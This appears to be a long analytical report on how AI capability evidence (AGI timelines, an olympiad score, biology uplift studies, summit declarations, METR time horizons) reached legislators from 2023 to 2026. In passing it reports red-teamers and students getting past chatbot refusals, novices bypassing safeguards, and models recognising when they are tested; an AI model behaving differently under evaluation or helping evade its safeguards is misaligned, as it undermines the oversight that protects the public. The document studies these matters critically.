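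Russell included hardly any of this in his opening statement. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of the hearing, he says that many researchers "now see AGI on the horizon" and that language models "do not constitute AGI, but they are a piece of the puzzle". His references to "Sparks of AGI", parrots and addition errors appear only in his prepared statement, some fifty pages later in the record.

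The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, had read the longer version, but he instead quoted Russell's story about Lord Rutherford. In 1933, Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day, another physicist worked out how a nuclear chain reaction could do it. The story is a reminder that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, but it is not evidence of how capable GPT-4 was.

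### Human-level speech, translation and vision

Russell made another comparison with people that attracted less attention. He wrote that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, had reached "roughly human-level performance in many important tasks", including speech recognition, machine translation and recognising objects in images. His testimony has more than forty notes, but none for this sentence. The claim broadly matches some well-known results from the previous decade:

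- Speech: in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016), Xiong and colleagues at Microsoft reported that their system matched professional transcribers on a standard set of recorded phone calls, with both getting about 6% of the words wrong. A year later, Saon and colleagues at IBM measured transcribers again and got a human error rate of about 5%.
- Translation: Hassan and colleagues, also at Microsoft, claimed parity in 2018 for translating Chinese news into English. Their judges rated one sentence at a time. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk had professional translators judge whole documents the same year, and they preferred the human version.
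- Vision: in 2015 He and colleagues, again at Microsoft, reported an error rate of 4.94% on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photos, compared with 5.1% for humans. The human figure came from one person who had practised on the categories.

"Roughly human-level" is a reasonable summary of these results if it refers only to the recordings, news stories and photos in the tests. The results don't show that a system can follow speech in a noisy room as well as people can, or that it can translate a contract. In two of the three cases, researchers again found a gap between the systems and people when they measured human performance more carefully.

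Russell himself gave the best argument for caution. His research group had studied Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player. Under the usual rating formula, a 1,000-point gap gives the weaker side an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(1000/400)), or about 0.3%, so the best human should win about one game in 300. Yet Russell wrote that an average player could beat the programs with an unusual but legal style of play that would not trouble a human opponent. "Average" may understate the skill needed, since the best-known human wins came from Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, though Pelrine told the Financial Times in February 2023 that an intermediate player could use the same method.

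The rating accurately measured how the programs did against opponents who played normally, but not how they would do against someone looking for a weakness. Russell concluded that apparently superhuman performance may sometimes be "illusory", because systems can fail in situations unlike those they trained on. Legislators could apply the same caution to any human-level claim, including the one Russell had made a few paragraphs earlier.

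### Bengio's timeline

Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on deep learning, told the subcommittee that he now expected human-level AI sooner than he once had. Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, defined it as AI comparable to or better than people at most cognitive tasks. He had previously expected it to take between a few decades and a century, but now thought "a few years to a couple of decades" was plausible, and wrote that Hinton and LeCun agreed.

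Bengio gave looser ranges elsewhere. In his opening statement he said "within a few years or decades", which has no clear upper limit. In a statement for the AI Insight Forum, a series of Senate meetings that began that autumn, he gave a range of a few years to a few decades. A senator could take the same forecast to mean that AGI was almost here or that it might not arrive until the 2050s.

Blumenthal credited all three witnesses with "objective, fact-based views" on the dangers. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who testified about biological weapons. Bengio's timeline was an expert judgement, and he said he had changed his mind because ChatGPT was much better than he had expected. He compared its fluency to the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. But he cited no experiment in which judges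 had done this with ChatGPT, only the observation that it "can feel human to many of us". For the Insight Forum, he instead cited progress since 2019, when the best model, GPT-2, could not reliably count to ten. Four years later, similar but larger systems could write software.

If the people who invented the technology failed to foresee ChatGPT, they had good reason to abandon their old forecasts, but their new ones could also be badly wrong, in either direction. Bengio's wide range partly reflects this uncertainty. He also told the senators in writing that human-level AI had not been reached, and that he and LeCun thought something to do with reasoning was still missing.

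### One to three years

By the subcommittee's hearing on September 17, 2024, forecasts for AGI had shortened. Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher who had sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, testified that the biggest gap between AI companies and the public was over AGI. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), she wrote that many people inside the companies thought they could build it within 10 or 20 years, "and some in as little as 1-3 years".

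Her time on the board put her in a good position to give this evidence about what insiders believed. She did not present it as a measurement of AI. She wrote that there were no agreed scientific methods for working out how fast AI was approaching AGI or for comparing different models' capabilities, and that she did not know how long there was to prepare.

Blumenthal shortened the forecast in his opening statement, before Toner spoke. In *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024), he says that AI as smart as people in 10 or 20 years is "no longer that far out in the future", and then that "one to three years has been the latest prediction". Toner had attributed the shorter prediction to some insiders and the longer one to many, and she kept that distinction in her opening statement a few minutes later.

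### The gold medal that OpenAI did not win

The next witness was William Saunders, who had worked on safety research at OpenAI for three years and resigned that February. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024) recalled training for years in high school for "a prestigious international computer science competition". Days before the hearing, OpenAI had announced a new model, o1. Saunders said that it "leaps from failing to qualify to winning a gold medal", a better result than his own. He also said that AGI was plausible in as little as three years, though "significant gaps" remained.

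He did not name the competition, but it was almost certainly the International Olympiad in Informatics, the main programming contest for high-school students. On September 12, OpenAI had published a 2024 olympiad result that fell short of a gold medal.

Contestants at the olympiad get six problems worth 100 points each and can submit up to 50 programs per problem. They keep their best score on each subtask of a problem, from any submission. About one contestant in twelve wins gold, one in six silver and one in four bronze, according to *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026), so about half win a medal. In 2024, contestants needed 217 points for bronze, 289 for silver and 360 for gold, according to *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025).

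OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that its system scored 213 under these rules. That put it at the 49th percentile, four points short of bronze. When OpenAI allowed it 10,000 submissions per problem, 200 times the limit, it scored 362.14, just above the gold threshold.

| System | Submissions per problem | Score out of 600 | Equivalent medal |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 variant, submissions picked at random | 50 | 156 | None |
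| o1 variant, as entered in the contest | 50 | 213 | None |
| o1 variant, limit relaxed | 10,000 | 362.14 | Gold |
| o3, tested afterwards on the same problems | 50 | 395.64 | Gold |

The submission limit matters because the system wrote thousands of candidate programs, most of them wrong. With 50 submissions, it had to choose the ones likely to be right, using a selection procedure OpenAI had built that added nearly 60 points. With 10,000, it could submit everything and let the judges find the correct programs. The higher score shows that the system could produce gold-standard solutions among a very large number of attempts. A programmer at work also has to know which solution to use, and the lower score is a better guide to that ability.

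The olympiad system was a version of o1 that OpenAI had trained further on programming. The version released to the public that week, o1-preview, was weaker than both. On Codeforces, o1-preview ranked at the 62nd percentile, o1 at the 89th and the olympiad system at the 93rd.

Saunders also said that an earlier model had failed to qualify, but it isn't clear which one, because OpenAI's announcement gives no olympiad score for an earlier model. The announcement does discuss qualifying for a different contest, the USA Mathematical Olympiad, where o1's best score was above the cutoff and GPT-4o's was far below it.

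Saunders told the senators under oath that a system had won a gold medal, when its actual result fell just short of bronze. He did not mention that the system had been specially trained, or that it reached a gold-level score only with 200 times the permitted number of submissions. There is no sign that he meant to mislead the senators, and the real result was still impressive for a machine competing with some of the world's best young programmers. His written testimony describes the result in the same way, omits the same conditions and cites no source.

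Hawley had introduced the panel as people without "quite the vested interest" of the executives who usually testify. That was true, but Saunders, who was criticising OpenAI, still claimed more for its model than the company had. In the same announcement, OpenAI had cautioned that beating PhDs on GPQA did not make o1 more capable than a PhD "in all respects". Critics can use a strong result to support a warning just as companies can use it to advertise, so a witness's independence from a company is no substitute for checking the number. The Decoder's *AGI system could be built in as little as three years* repeated the gold medal line as part of Saunders's evidence.

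### What later progress bore out

Within a year, Saunders's claim was true of other systems. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reported that an early version of the company's next model, o3, had scored 395.64 on the 2024 problems with the normal 50 submissions and a much simpler way of choosing them. At the 2025 olympiad, OpenAI reached a gold-medal score in the online track with general-purpose models that it had not trained for the event, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal level score* (2025). By March 2026, a company outside the leading American labs had also reached a gold-medal score. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a model from the chipmaker Nvidia that scored 439.28 on the 2025 problems.

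Test conditions continued to affect scores. In mid-2025, *Humanity's Last Code Exam* gave three strong models five attempts each at the 2024 problems. The best scored 138, compared with the 213 that OpenAI's specially prepared system had scored the year before.

Russell's doubt about deliberation was sound in 2023 but soon out of date. Models such as o1 reason at length before they answer, and OpenAI found that they did better the longer they reasoned. On hard problems, o3 often wrote a simple, slow program to check the answers of its faster one. Bubeck had found this kind of trying things out missing in GPT-4. Russell had also predicted that more data and computing power would probably not lead to AGI without new ideas. Progress since then fits this prediction better than the view that models improve simply by getting bigger, because o1 and o3 owed much of their improvement to a different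 kind of training, in which models learn by trial and error on problems with checkable answers.

The limit that Bubeck considered clearest no longer holds either. He had said that proving new theorems would be an unambiguous demonstration, and wondered aloud what would happen if GPT-5 proved the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the hypothesis after working on it with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its mathematics library, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

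None of this settles whether GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI in 2023. Later models can do far more, but their abilities don't show what GPT-4 could do. The version that Microsoft tested never became public. Outsiders can no longer run the weaker experiment of testing the public version either, because OpenAI withdrew it from its service for developers in October 2026.

Both timelines are also still open, since Bengio's range extends into the 2040s and the three years Saunders thought plausible end in September 2027. Toner's point about measurement applies to both, because people who disagree about what counts as AGI will also disagree about whether it arrived within the predicted time.

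## Biology tests as evidence of danger, 2023 to 2026

At the Senate hearing of July 25, 2023, Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that AI could soon enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. This forecast is easier to check than the timelines for AGI because it covers one kind of task and a short period. Researchers have since tested parts of it with question sets, planning exercises and laboratory trials.

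### A forecast loses its conditions

Amodei told the senators that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks. Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to study whether AI could supply that knowledge. He said that models at the time could fill in some of these steps, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". He extrapolated that there was "a substantial risk" that models could fill in all of them within two to three years.

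In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) limited his forecast to the case where "appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he left this condition out of his opening statement, though he mentioned soon after the forecast that Anthropic had added safeguards to its own models. During questions he made the danger sound more certain and closer. He said the biological risks were "likely to come in 2 to 3 years", and at the end he advised senators to target "2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024".

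Blumenthal shortened Amodei's forecast before Amodei had spoken. Having read the written testimony, he said that "a number of you" put the most severe biological dangers two years away, and that it "may be shorter" because chips and algorithms were improving so fast. Amodei's forecast was two to three years and came with a condition, which Blumenthal left out. Amodei had also used the growth in chips and algorithms to reach that forecast, so Blumenthal counted the same evidence twice. Russell's written testimony gives no date for biological attacks, so "a number of you" overstated how many witnesses had made the forecast.

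Press coverage also varied. Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* kept close to Amodei's words, reporting that AI could help otherwise unskilled people develop biological weapons. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) reported that Amodei had warned that AI was much closer than expected to overtaking human intelligence, which was nearer to Bengio's subject than to Amodei's.

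### What Anthropic published

The day after the hearing, Anthropic described its study in a blog post, *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023). Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours questioning a model that lacked the public version's protective monitoring, and had learned to get around its refusals. They found that it sometimes gave accurate, detailed answers at an expert level. This was infrequent in most areas, but larger models did better.

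Anthropic wrote that it had developed quantitative tests, but it published no scores, saying that the details were highly sensitive. That is a fair reason to withhold the test questions, but less clearly a reason to withhold every score. Amodei offered senators a private briefing and said that all the officials he had briefed found the results "disquieting".

Anthropic also made a weaker claim in the post than Amodei did in his testimony. It thought a model could speed up efforts to misuse biology compared with the internet alone, but that this effect was "likely small today". It listed measuring that speed-up as a future experiment. So when Amodei testified, the company had expert opinions on what the model knew, but had reported no experiment on how much the model would help anyone.

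The extrapolation is just as hard to check. In his written testimony, Amodei measured progress by multiplying the number of chips used in training (growing two- to fivefold a year), their speed (doubling every one to two years) and the efficiency of the algorithms (doubling every year). That gives growth of 6 to 20 times a year, or about 30 to 8,000 times over two to three years. But this measures what goes into training, and Amodei did not say how much it would have to grow to get from "some of these steps" to all of them. The range is also wide enough to fit many answers.

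### One hour at MIT

Russell's written testimony to the subcommittee included a second piece of evidence about biology, an "LLM-based experiment conducted with students at MIT" (an LLM is a large language model). He called the result disturbing, then quoted a long passage about what chatbots had told the students in an hour.

The paper he quoted described its method more modestly than the word "experiment" suggests. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) called the work "a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments". Non-scientist students and instructors worked in three groups of three or four, at most twelve people in all. Each group used one computer to ask chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic, then reported its findings. The researchers kept no detailed records and based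 the paper on these reports.

The exercise had no control group working without chatbots. The students could also use search engines on their own devices and had already heard experts talk about deliberate pandemics, so nobody can say how much of what they learned was due to AI. The exercise did show that the safeguards of the time were unreliable, because two groups got past occasional refusals with known tricks and the third met no refusals at all.

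Soice and colleagues acknowledged that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic. Yet they predicted in their paper's abstract that AI would make dangerous agents widely accessible, "even to people with little or no laboratory training". The students did no laboratory work for the exercise. Russell left out the number of students and the caveats, even in his written statement.

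### Two null results in early 2024

Within about six months of the hearing, two organisations had run uplift studies, which compare people who have AI with people who do not. Anthropic had put off making this comparison.

RAND (2024), a research institute that often works for the US government, asked teams of researchers to play hostile groups planning a biological attack. It randomly assigned some teams to use a language model and the internet, and the others to use only the internet. Each team member could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks, and experts then scored the plans for feasibility. There were 12 main teams and three extra ones with different backgrounds, according to the forum summary *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism*. The scores with and without AI did not differ by a statistically significant amount, and the experts judged none of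 the plans viable.

OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* on January 31, 2024. The company recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course, and asked them to complete written tasks. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be conclusive.

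These tests were much better than the MIT exercise, and RAND in particular had no obvious reason to play down the danger. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, had raised similar concerns in the Senate in March 2023. But with a dozen teams, only a large difference would have stood out from chance. Both studies used models from 2023, and neither tested whether anyone could carry out a plan. Walsh (2024) pointed out in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the OpenAI study measured access to information, so even "mild uplift" might overstate the effect on someone's ability to create a threat.

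Walsh also reported that critics thought OpenAI had used an inappropriate statistical correction, which made it harder for any result to count as significant. Researchers often apply such corrections when they measure many outcomes, because some will look significant by luck, but a strict correction can also hide a real effect.

People exaggerated these results as well. A second forum post was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, but OpenAI had found a small, uncertain effect.

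### Outscoring the virologists

The strongest test results came in 2025 from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Götting and colleagues built with virologists. Its 279 questions are about solving practical problems in virology experiments and leave out explicitly hazardous material. To get a question right, a model or person must pick all the correct statements from a list of four to ten and no incorrect ones, so blind guessing would rarely succeed.

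Expert virologists scored 22.2% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI or colleagues. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model in the original VCT study outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even on questions in their own specialities. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) ran 27 models ten times each on eight biology tests. The top score on the text-only part of the VCT had more than quadrupled since late 2022, and OpenAI's o3 scored twice as high as the experts.

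The comparison group here is far more relevant than the February bar candidates were for GPT-4, but the result still supports only a narrow claim. A model that outscores 94% of virologists on these questions is better at troubleshooting experiments in writing than most people who do them, but it hasn't done an experiment or helped anyone else do one. Developers now acknowledge this limit. *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026, describes the VCT as a measure of virology knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability". It also warns that its results are for text only, since 172 of the 279 questions need images.

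### Novices with a keyboard and novices at a bench

A model with a high score on a biology test makes novices more dangerous only if it can give the right answer, the novice can get that answer from it and recognise it as right, and the novice can then do the physical lab work. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) tests the first of these conditions. Two studies published in February 2026 tested the other two, with very different results.

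Zhang and colleagues looked at whether novices can get good answers. They gave people with little biology experience difficult digital tasks, some with a choice of AI models and some with only the internet. On the VCT, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, so the AI took them from far below the experts to slightly above them. (The experts had no AI, so this does not show that a novice would beat a virologist who did.)

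The headline result was that AI made novices "4.16 times more accurate" across all tasks. That figure is a ratio of odds; accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, which is closer to three and a half times. Only ten people answered the question sets, including the VCT. Each answered many questions, alternating between having AI and not having it. Another 47 people did the coding tasks. The gain is probably too large to be due to chance, but ten people are a small sample for drawing conclusions about novices in general.

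Models working alone often beat novices who were using them. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research, the models scored 60.5% and the novices with AI 42.2%, so the novices fell well short of what the models could do alone. AI gave no advantage on a long virology task for which everyone received the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect that having the paper removed the need to search, which may be where AI helps most.

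*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment run from June to August 2025. In 39 sessions of four hours each, 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience worked alone through tasks modelled on producing a virus. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters, and gave the other 76 only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

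The main outcome was how many people completed the three core tasks.

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by specialists and experienced forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

That is five people without AI and four with it. Everyone had expected AI to more than double the success rate.

So few people finished that, by Hong and colleagues' calculation, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. There were signs of a smaller benefit. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group) and got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks put the likely gain at about 1.4 times, though anything from a slight loss to 2.6 times was plausible. This analysis was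 not part of the original plan, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

The novices' own reports help explain the gap between the test scores and the laboratory results. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a manual skill is easier to learn by watching someone do it. The models often gave wrong details in the most technical task, which a beginner is unlikely to notice. Experts wrote the VCT's questions in the language of someone who already knows what to ask. Between the second week and the eighth, the people with AI lost some confidence in it, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

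The two results are compatible. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on a smaller pilot study, defines real uplift as raising a beginner's practical skills enough to perform a complex technical task competently. By that standard, Hong and colleagues came closer to measuring uplift than Zhang and colleagues, who measured one component of it.

### Which results reached Congress

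Witnesses had no null results to cite in July 2023, but they did by September 2024. That month, however, William Saunders, the former OpenAI researcher who overstated o1's olympiad result, told the Senate that o1 was the first system to show steps towards biological weapons risk. He said it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. This matched what OpenAI had reported, but the company had also concluded that the model did not enable non-experts to create biological threats, because they would still need hands-on laboratory skills. Saunders did not mention that conclusion.

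Pannu told a House subcommittee in December 2025 that models exceeded human experts in academic subjects including biology. This was again a claim about knowledge, and the large laboratory trial was not published until two months later.

Three hearings are too few to show how often witnesses have cited each kind of result, but in these three, witnesses conveyed the alarming findings more clearly than the reassuring ones. That may be due less to bias than to the purpose of a hearing on risk, and an inconclusive result is also hard to build five minutes of testimony around. Still, legislators who hear only the warnings will get a one-sided picture of the evidence.

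Despite RAND's null result, experts from RAND and Johns Hopkins used *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* to urge governments to move faster to establish which biological risks matter most and how to test for them. By 2026, according to Hong and colleagues, the White House and three leading developers were among those who had called AI's effect on biosecurity an important emerging risk.

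### Safeguards without proof

In early 2025, Anthropic ran small trials with its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk*, the model gave novices "some amount of uplift" in planning tasks, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Experts who examined the model disagreed about how much it had improved.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. Zhang and colleagues report that the company's trials with novices contributed to the decision. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the danger threshold, but did not say that it had. In July, OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the product as highly capable in biology, while saying it lacked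 definitive evidence that a novice could use it to cause severe harm.

Adding safeguards because the risk could not be ruled out reversed the burden of proof. A company needs much less evidence to do that than a witness needs to say that AI will enable attacks. The company's decision is therefore poor evidence that the 2023 forecast came true, even though it is easy to cite as confirmation.

The safeguards also seem to have been imperfect. In Zhang and colleagues' study, almost 90% of the novices who had AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them, though most of those novices used models older than Claude Opus 4.

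### How the forecast fared

The two to three years in Amodei's forecast ended between July 2025 and July 2026. He was right that AI's knowledge of biology would improve quickly, and roughly right about when. In less than two years, models went from filling in some expert steps unreliably to outscoring most virologists. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, that AI agents could manage initial interactions with specialised biological software, which might lower the expertise needed to use it.

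The larger claim, that models would fill in "all the missing pieces" for many more people, remains unproven. Hong and colleagues' trial is the closest to a direct test, because it took place as the forecast period began and used models without safety filters, roughly as Amodei's written condition required. Its results are evidence against the forecast for complete beginners in mid-2025. They provide little evidence about people with some training, who would need less help, or about the better models of mid-2026. The absence of an attack does not settle the question either, because developers added safeguards and a "substantial risk" can be real without leading to an attack.

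The case for acting early on the evidence from 2023 is that a single successful attack could kill a great many people, while some of the precautions were easy to take. Anthropic had already found that simple changes in training made harmful answers less common. Waiting for strong evidence also has a drawback. Hong and colleagues took six months to publish after their trial ended, and by then the companies had newer models. Amodei told the senators that the science of testing AI was "in its infancy" and asked for money for better measurement, a request that suited weak evidence.

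There is also a strong case that he and others oversold it. Senators heard about an unpublished study and were told in writing about a one-hour class exercise. Neither compared people with AI to people without it. Researchers who made that comparison found no clear effect in early 2024. A laboratory comparison in summer 2025 also found no clear effect on the main outcome, with 73 of 77 people failing with AI and 71 of 76 failing without it. Blumenthal's two years, taken literally, would have put the danger in that same summer.

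The evidence was good enough to justify testing models and limiting dangerous answers, but too weak to support a predicted date. Amodei's written version comes close to reflecting this because it includes a condition and describes a "substantial risk", but senators heard shorter versions that do not make the weakness of the prediction clear.

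## Summit declarations, government strategies and the EU's AI law, 2023 to early 2026

In late October 2023, three months after Amodei's testimony, the British government published *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper on what the most advanced AI models could do. A week later, it hosted the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park. On biological and chemical weapons, the government wrote that it was unclear whether models added anything to existing tools such as web search, "as studies do not yet control for this". Senators could have used this caveat in July, since neither of the studies they had heard or read about made that comparison.

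Governments have since backed both summit declarations and scientific reports on AI. Dozens of countries negotiate the declarations, which run to a few pages. Nearly all the test results are in the reports, which researchers write and which can run to hundreds of pages.

### Exam scores in the British paper

Many of the discussion paper's more than 270 footnotes cite tests. In the introduction, the government wrote that the most advanced systems can "score highly on school exams". A later list of abilities specifies high-school and undergraduate exams, cites OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, and opens with "with varying degrees of success and reliability". The introduction, which probably has more readers, lacks that qualifier.

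The government was more careful about percentiles than the press had been. Its timeline of AI achievements describes GPT-4's results on the law school admission test, the GRE and the maths part of the SAT as "above-median". It leaves out the claim that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, which Martínez had disputed that May. "Above-median" is safer because changing the comparison group is less likely to make it false.

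One result, however, appeared without its comparison group. According to the paper, GPT-3.5 scored below most humans on calculus questions, while GPT-4 scored "around the median human level". This matches OpenAI's results for AP Calculus BC, an exam American high-school students take after an advanced course. GPT-4 scored between the 43rd and 59th percentiles of those students. Most adults would fail the exam, so the British wording makes GPT-4 sound considerably weaker than it was.

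The government used a graph of scores on the benchmarks MMLU and BIG-bench to show that scores rise with the amount of computation used in training, and did not compare models with people. It added that average scores across many tasks are fairly predictable, but performance on a specific real-world problem is much harder to predict.

The paper also borrows examples from "Sparks of AGI" but doesn't adopt its conclusion. It reprints the egg-stacking puzzle with answers from GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4. The progress is easy to see, since GPT-2 replied with a request for collaborators on a project, but the comparison uses only one answer per model. A footnote calls the Microsoft team's examples of general reasoning "putative". The main text also gives contrary evidence, including a finding that models do worse when researchers reword a question so that it no longer resembles the training data.

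The government thought the tests could miss abilities that users later discovered. It described safety testing as "ad-hoc, with no established standards, scientific grounding or engineering best practices". It cited surveys in which the median researcher gave human-level AI a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2035, then wrote that many researchers, "if not most", did not expect it within twenty years.

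All this makes the paper a better guide to the evidence than most of that year's testimony. Candour was also easier because the government had labelled it a discussion paper that did not represent government policy. The government announced in *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* that the paper drew on intelligence assessments, which readers cannot see or check.

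### Four summits and no scores

The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration on November 1, 2023. They wrote that the most capable models could cause serious, "even catastrophic", harm, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. The declaration contains no benchmark, exam result or experiment. Its main qualification is that the models' capabilities are hard to predict because nobody fully understands them.

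In one passage of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, the signatories say that developers of "unusually powerful and potentially harmful" systems have a particular responsibility for safety tests, and encourage them to publish plans to measure dangerous capabilities. The passage sets no level of danger at which a developer should act.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers came closer to describing risks that could be tested. They wrote that a model would pose a severe risk if it could "meaningfully assist" non-state groups in making or using chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight. Uplift studies can test for meaningful assistance. RAND and OpenAI had published inconclusive results from such studies a few months earlier, but the ministers cited none. At the same summit, sixteen AI companies promised to define the thresholds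 at which risks would become intolerable, which left the companies to choose the tests.

The Paris statement of February 2025 shifted focus from dangerous capabilities to access, sustainability and jobs. Around sixty countries signed it, but the United States and Britain did not. The British government objected that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. Both countries signed the New Delhi declaration of February 2026, which is mostly about spreading AI's economic and social benefits. At the New Delhi summit, AI companies also voluntarily committed, separately from the declaration, to test models in more languages and cultural settings.

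| Text | Named benchmarks | What it contains about capability | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government discussion paper, 2023 | Yes | Exam results, examples, trends | Memorisation, weak testing methods, disagreement among experts |
| Bletchley, 2023 | None | Potential for catastrophic harm | Capabilities poorly understood |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | None | Specific dangers, such as help with weapons | Phrased as possibilities |
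| Paris, 2025 | None | General statements about rapid change | Hardly any |
| New Delhi, 2026 | None | General statements about AI's promise | Hardly any |
| International AI Safety Report, 2024 to 2026 | Yes | Scores, trends and experiments | Tests may not predict real-world performance |

Negotiated declarations have good reasons to leave out test scores. Every signatory has to accept every sentence, and a score might soon be out of date. The declarations therefore contain almost no errors about test results, but they also don't include the evidence behind the view of 28 countries that catastrophic harm was possible.

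### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley commissioned a scientific report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, to supply that evidence. An interim edition came out in May 2024, before the Seoul summit, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. About a hundred experts contributed to each full edition, and an advisory panel nominated by some thirty governments, the EU and other international bodies commented on the drafts. The writers controlled the content, so unlike the diplomats they could report results that a government disliked.

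OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, after the experts had finished the first full edition, so Bengio added a note about it. He included its scores on GPQA, ARC-AGI and other benchmarks, and wrote that o3 outperformed "many (but not all)" human experts on some of them. He did not claim in the note that o3 could do an expert's job. OpenAI had not yet released the model, so most researchers could not check the scores, much as they could not check Microsoft's tests of an early version of GPT-4.

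The experts gave no date for human-level AI in that edition. They reported disagreeing about whether progress over the coming months and years would be slow, rapid or extremely rapid.

To keep up, Bengio's team published two shorter updates in late 2025. The October update covered capabilities, including gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and the November update mostly covered safeguards. In the February 2026 edition, the experts reported results like these but warned that AI's abilities were "jagged", meaning that a model could solve an olympiad problem and still fail at something much simpler. They also described an "evaluation gap" between test results and performance in actual use. One reason for the gap was that some models had become better at recognising when someone was testing them.

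These caveats tend to be left out of five-minute statements. The report presents them next to the scores, but a legislator who reads only the summary will see much less of them.

### Half an hour or five hours

By 2025, the reports needed a measure on which models would not reach the top score as quickly as they had on GPQA. In March of that year, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed one in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The measure, called a time horizon, is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person.

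METR's researchers first collected tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take a person anywhere from a few seconds to many hours. They timed skilled people on them and then had AI models attempt the same tasks. Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, so the researchers fitted a curve to each model's results:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and k describes how steeply P falls as tasks get longer. The horizon, h, is the task length at which P is one half.

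For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025, h was 59 minutes and k was about 1. The formula gives a success rate of 1 / (1 + 15/59), or about 80%, on tasks that take a person 15 minutes, and about 33% on tasks that take two hours. The rate would reach 99% only on tasks of around 36 seconds, but that estimate extends the curve well beyond what the data can support.

So a one-hour horizon, which is based on a 50% success rate, does not mean that a model can reliably do an hour's work, nor does it measure how long the model runs. Handing over work without checking it requires a much higher success rate, and METR also publishes a horizon for 80% success.

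| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 minutes | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 14.5 hours | about 1 hour |

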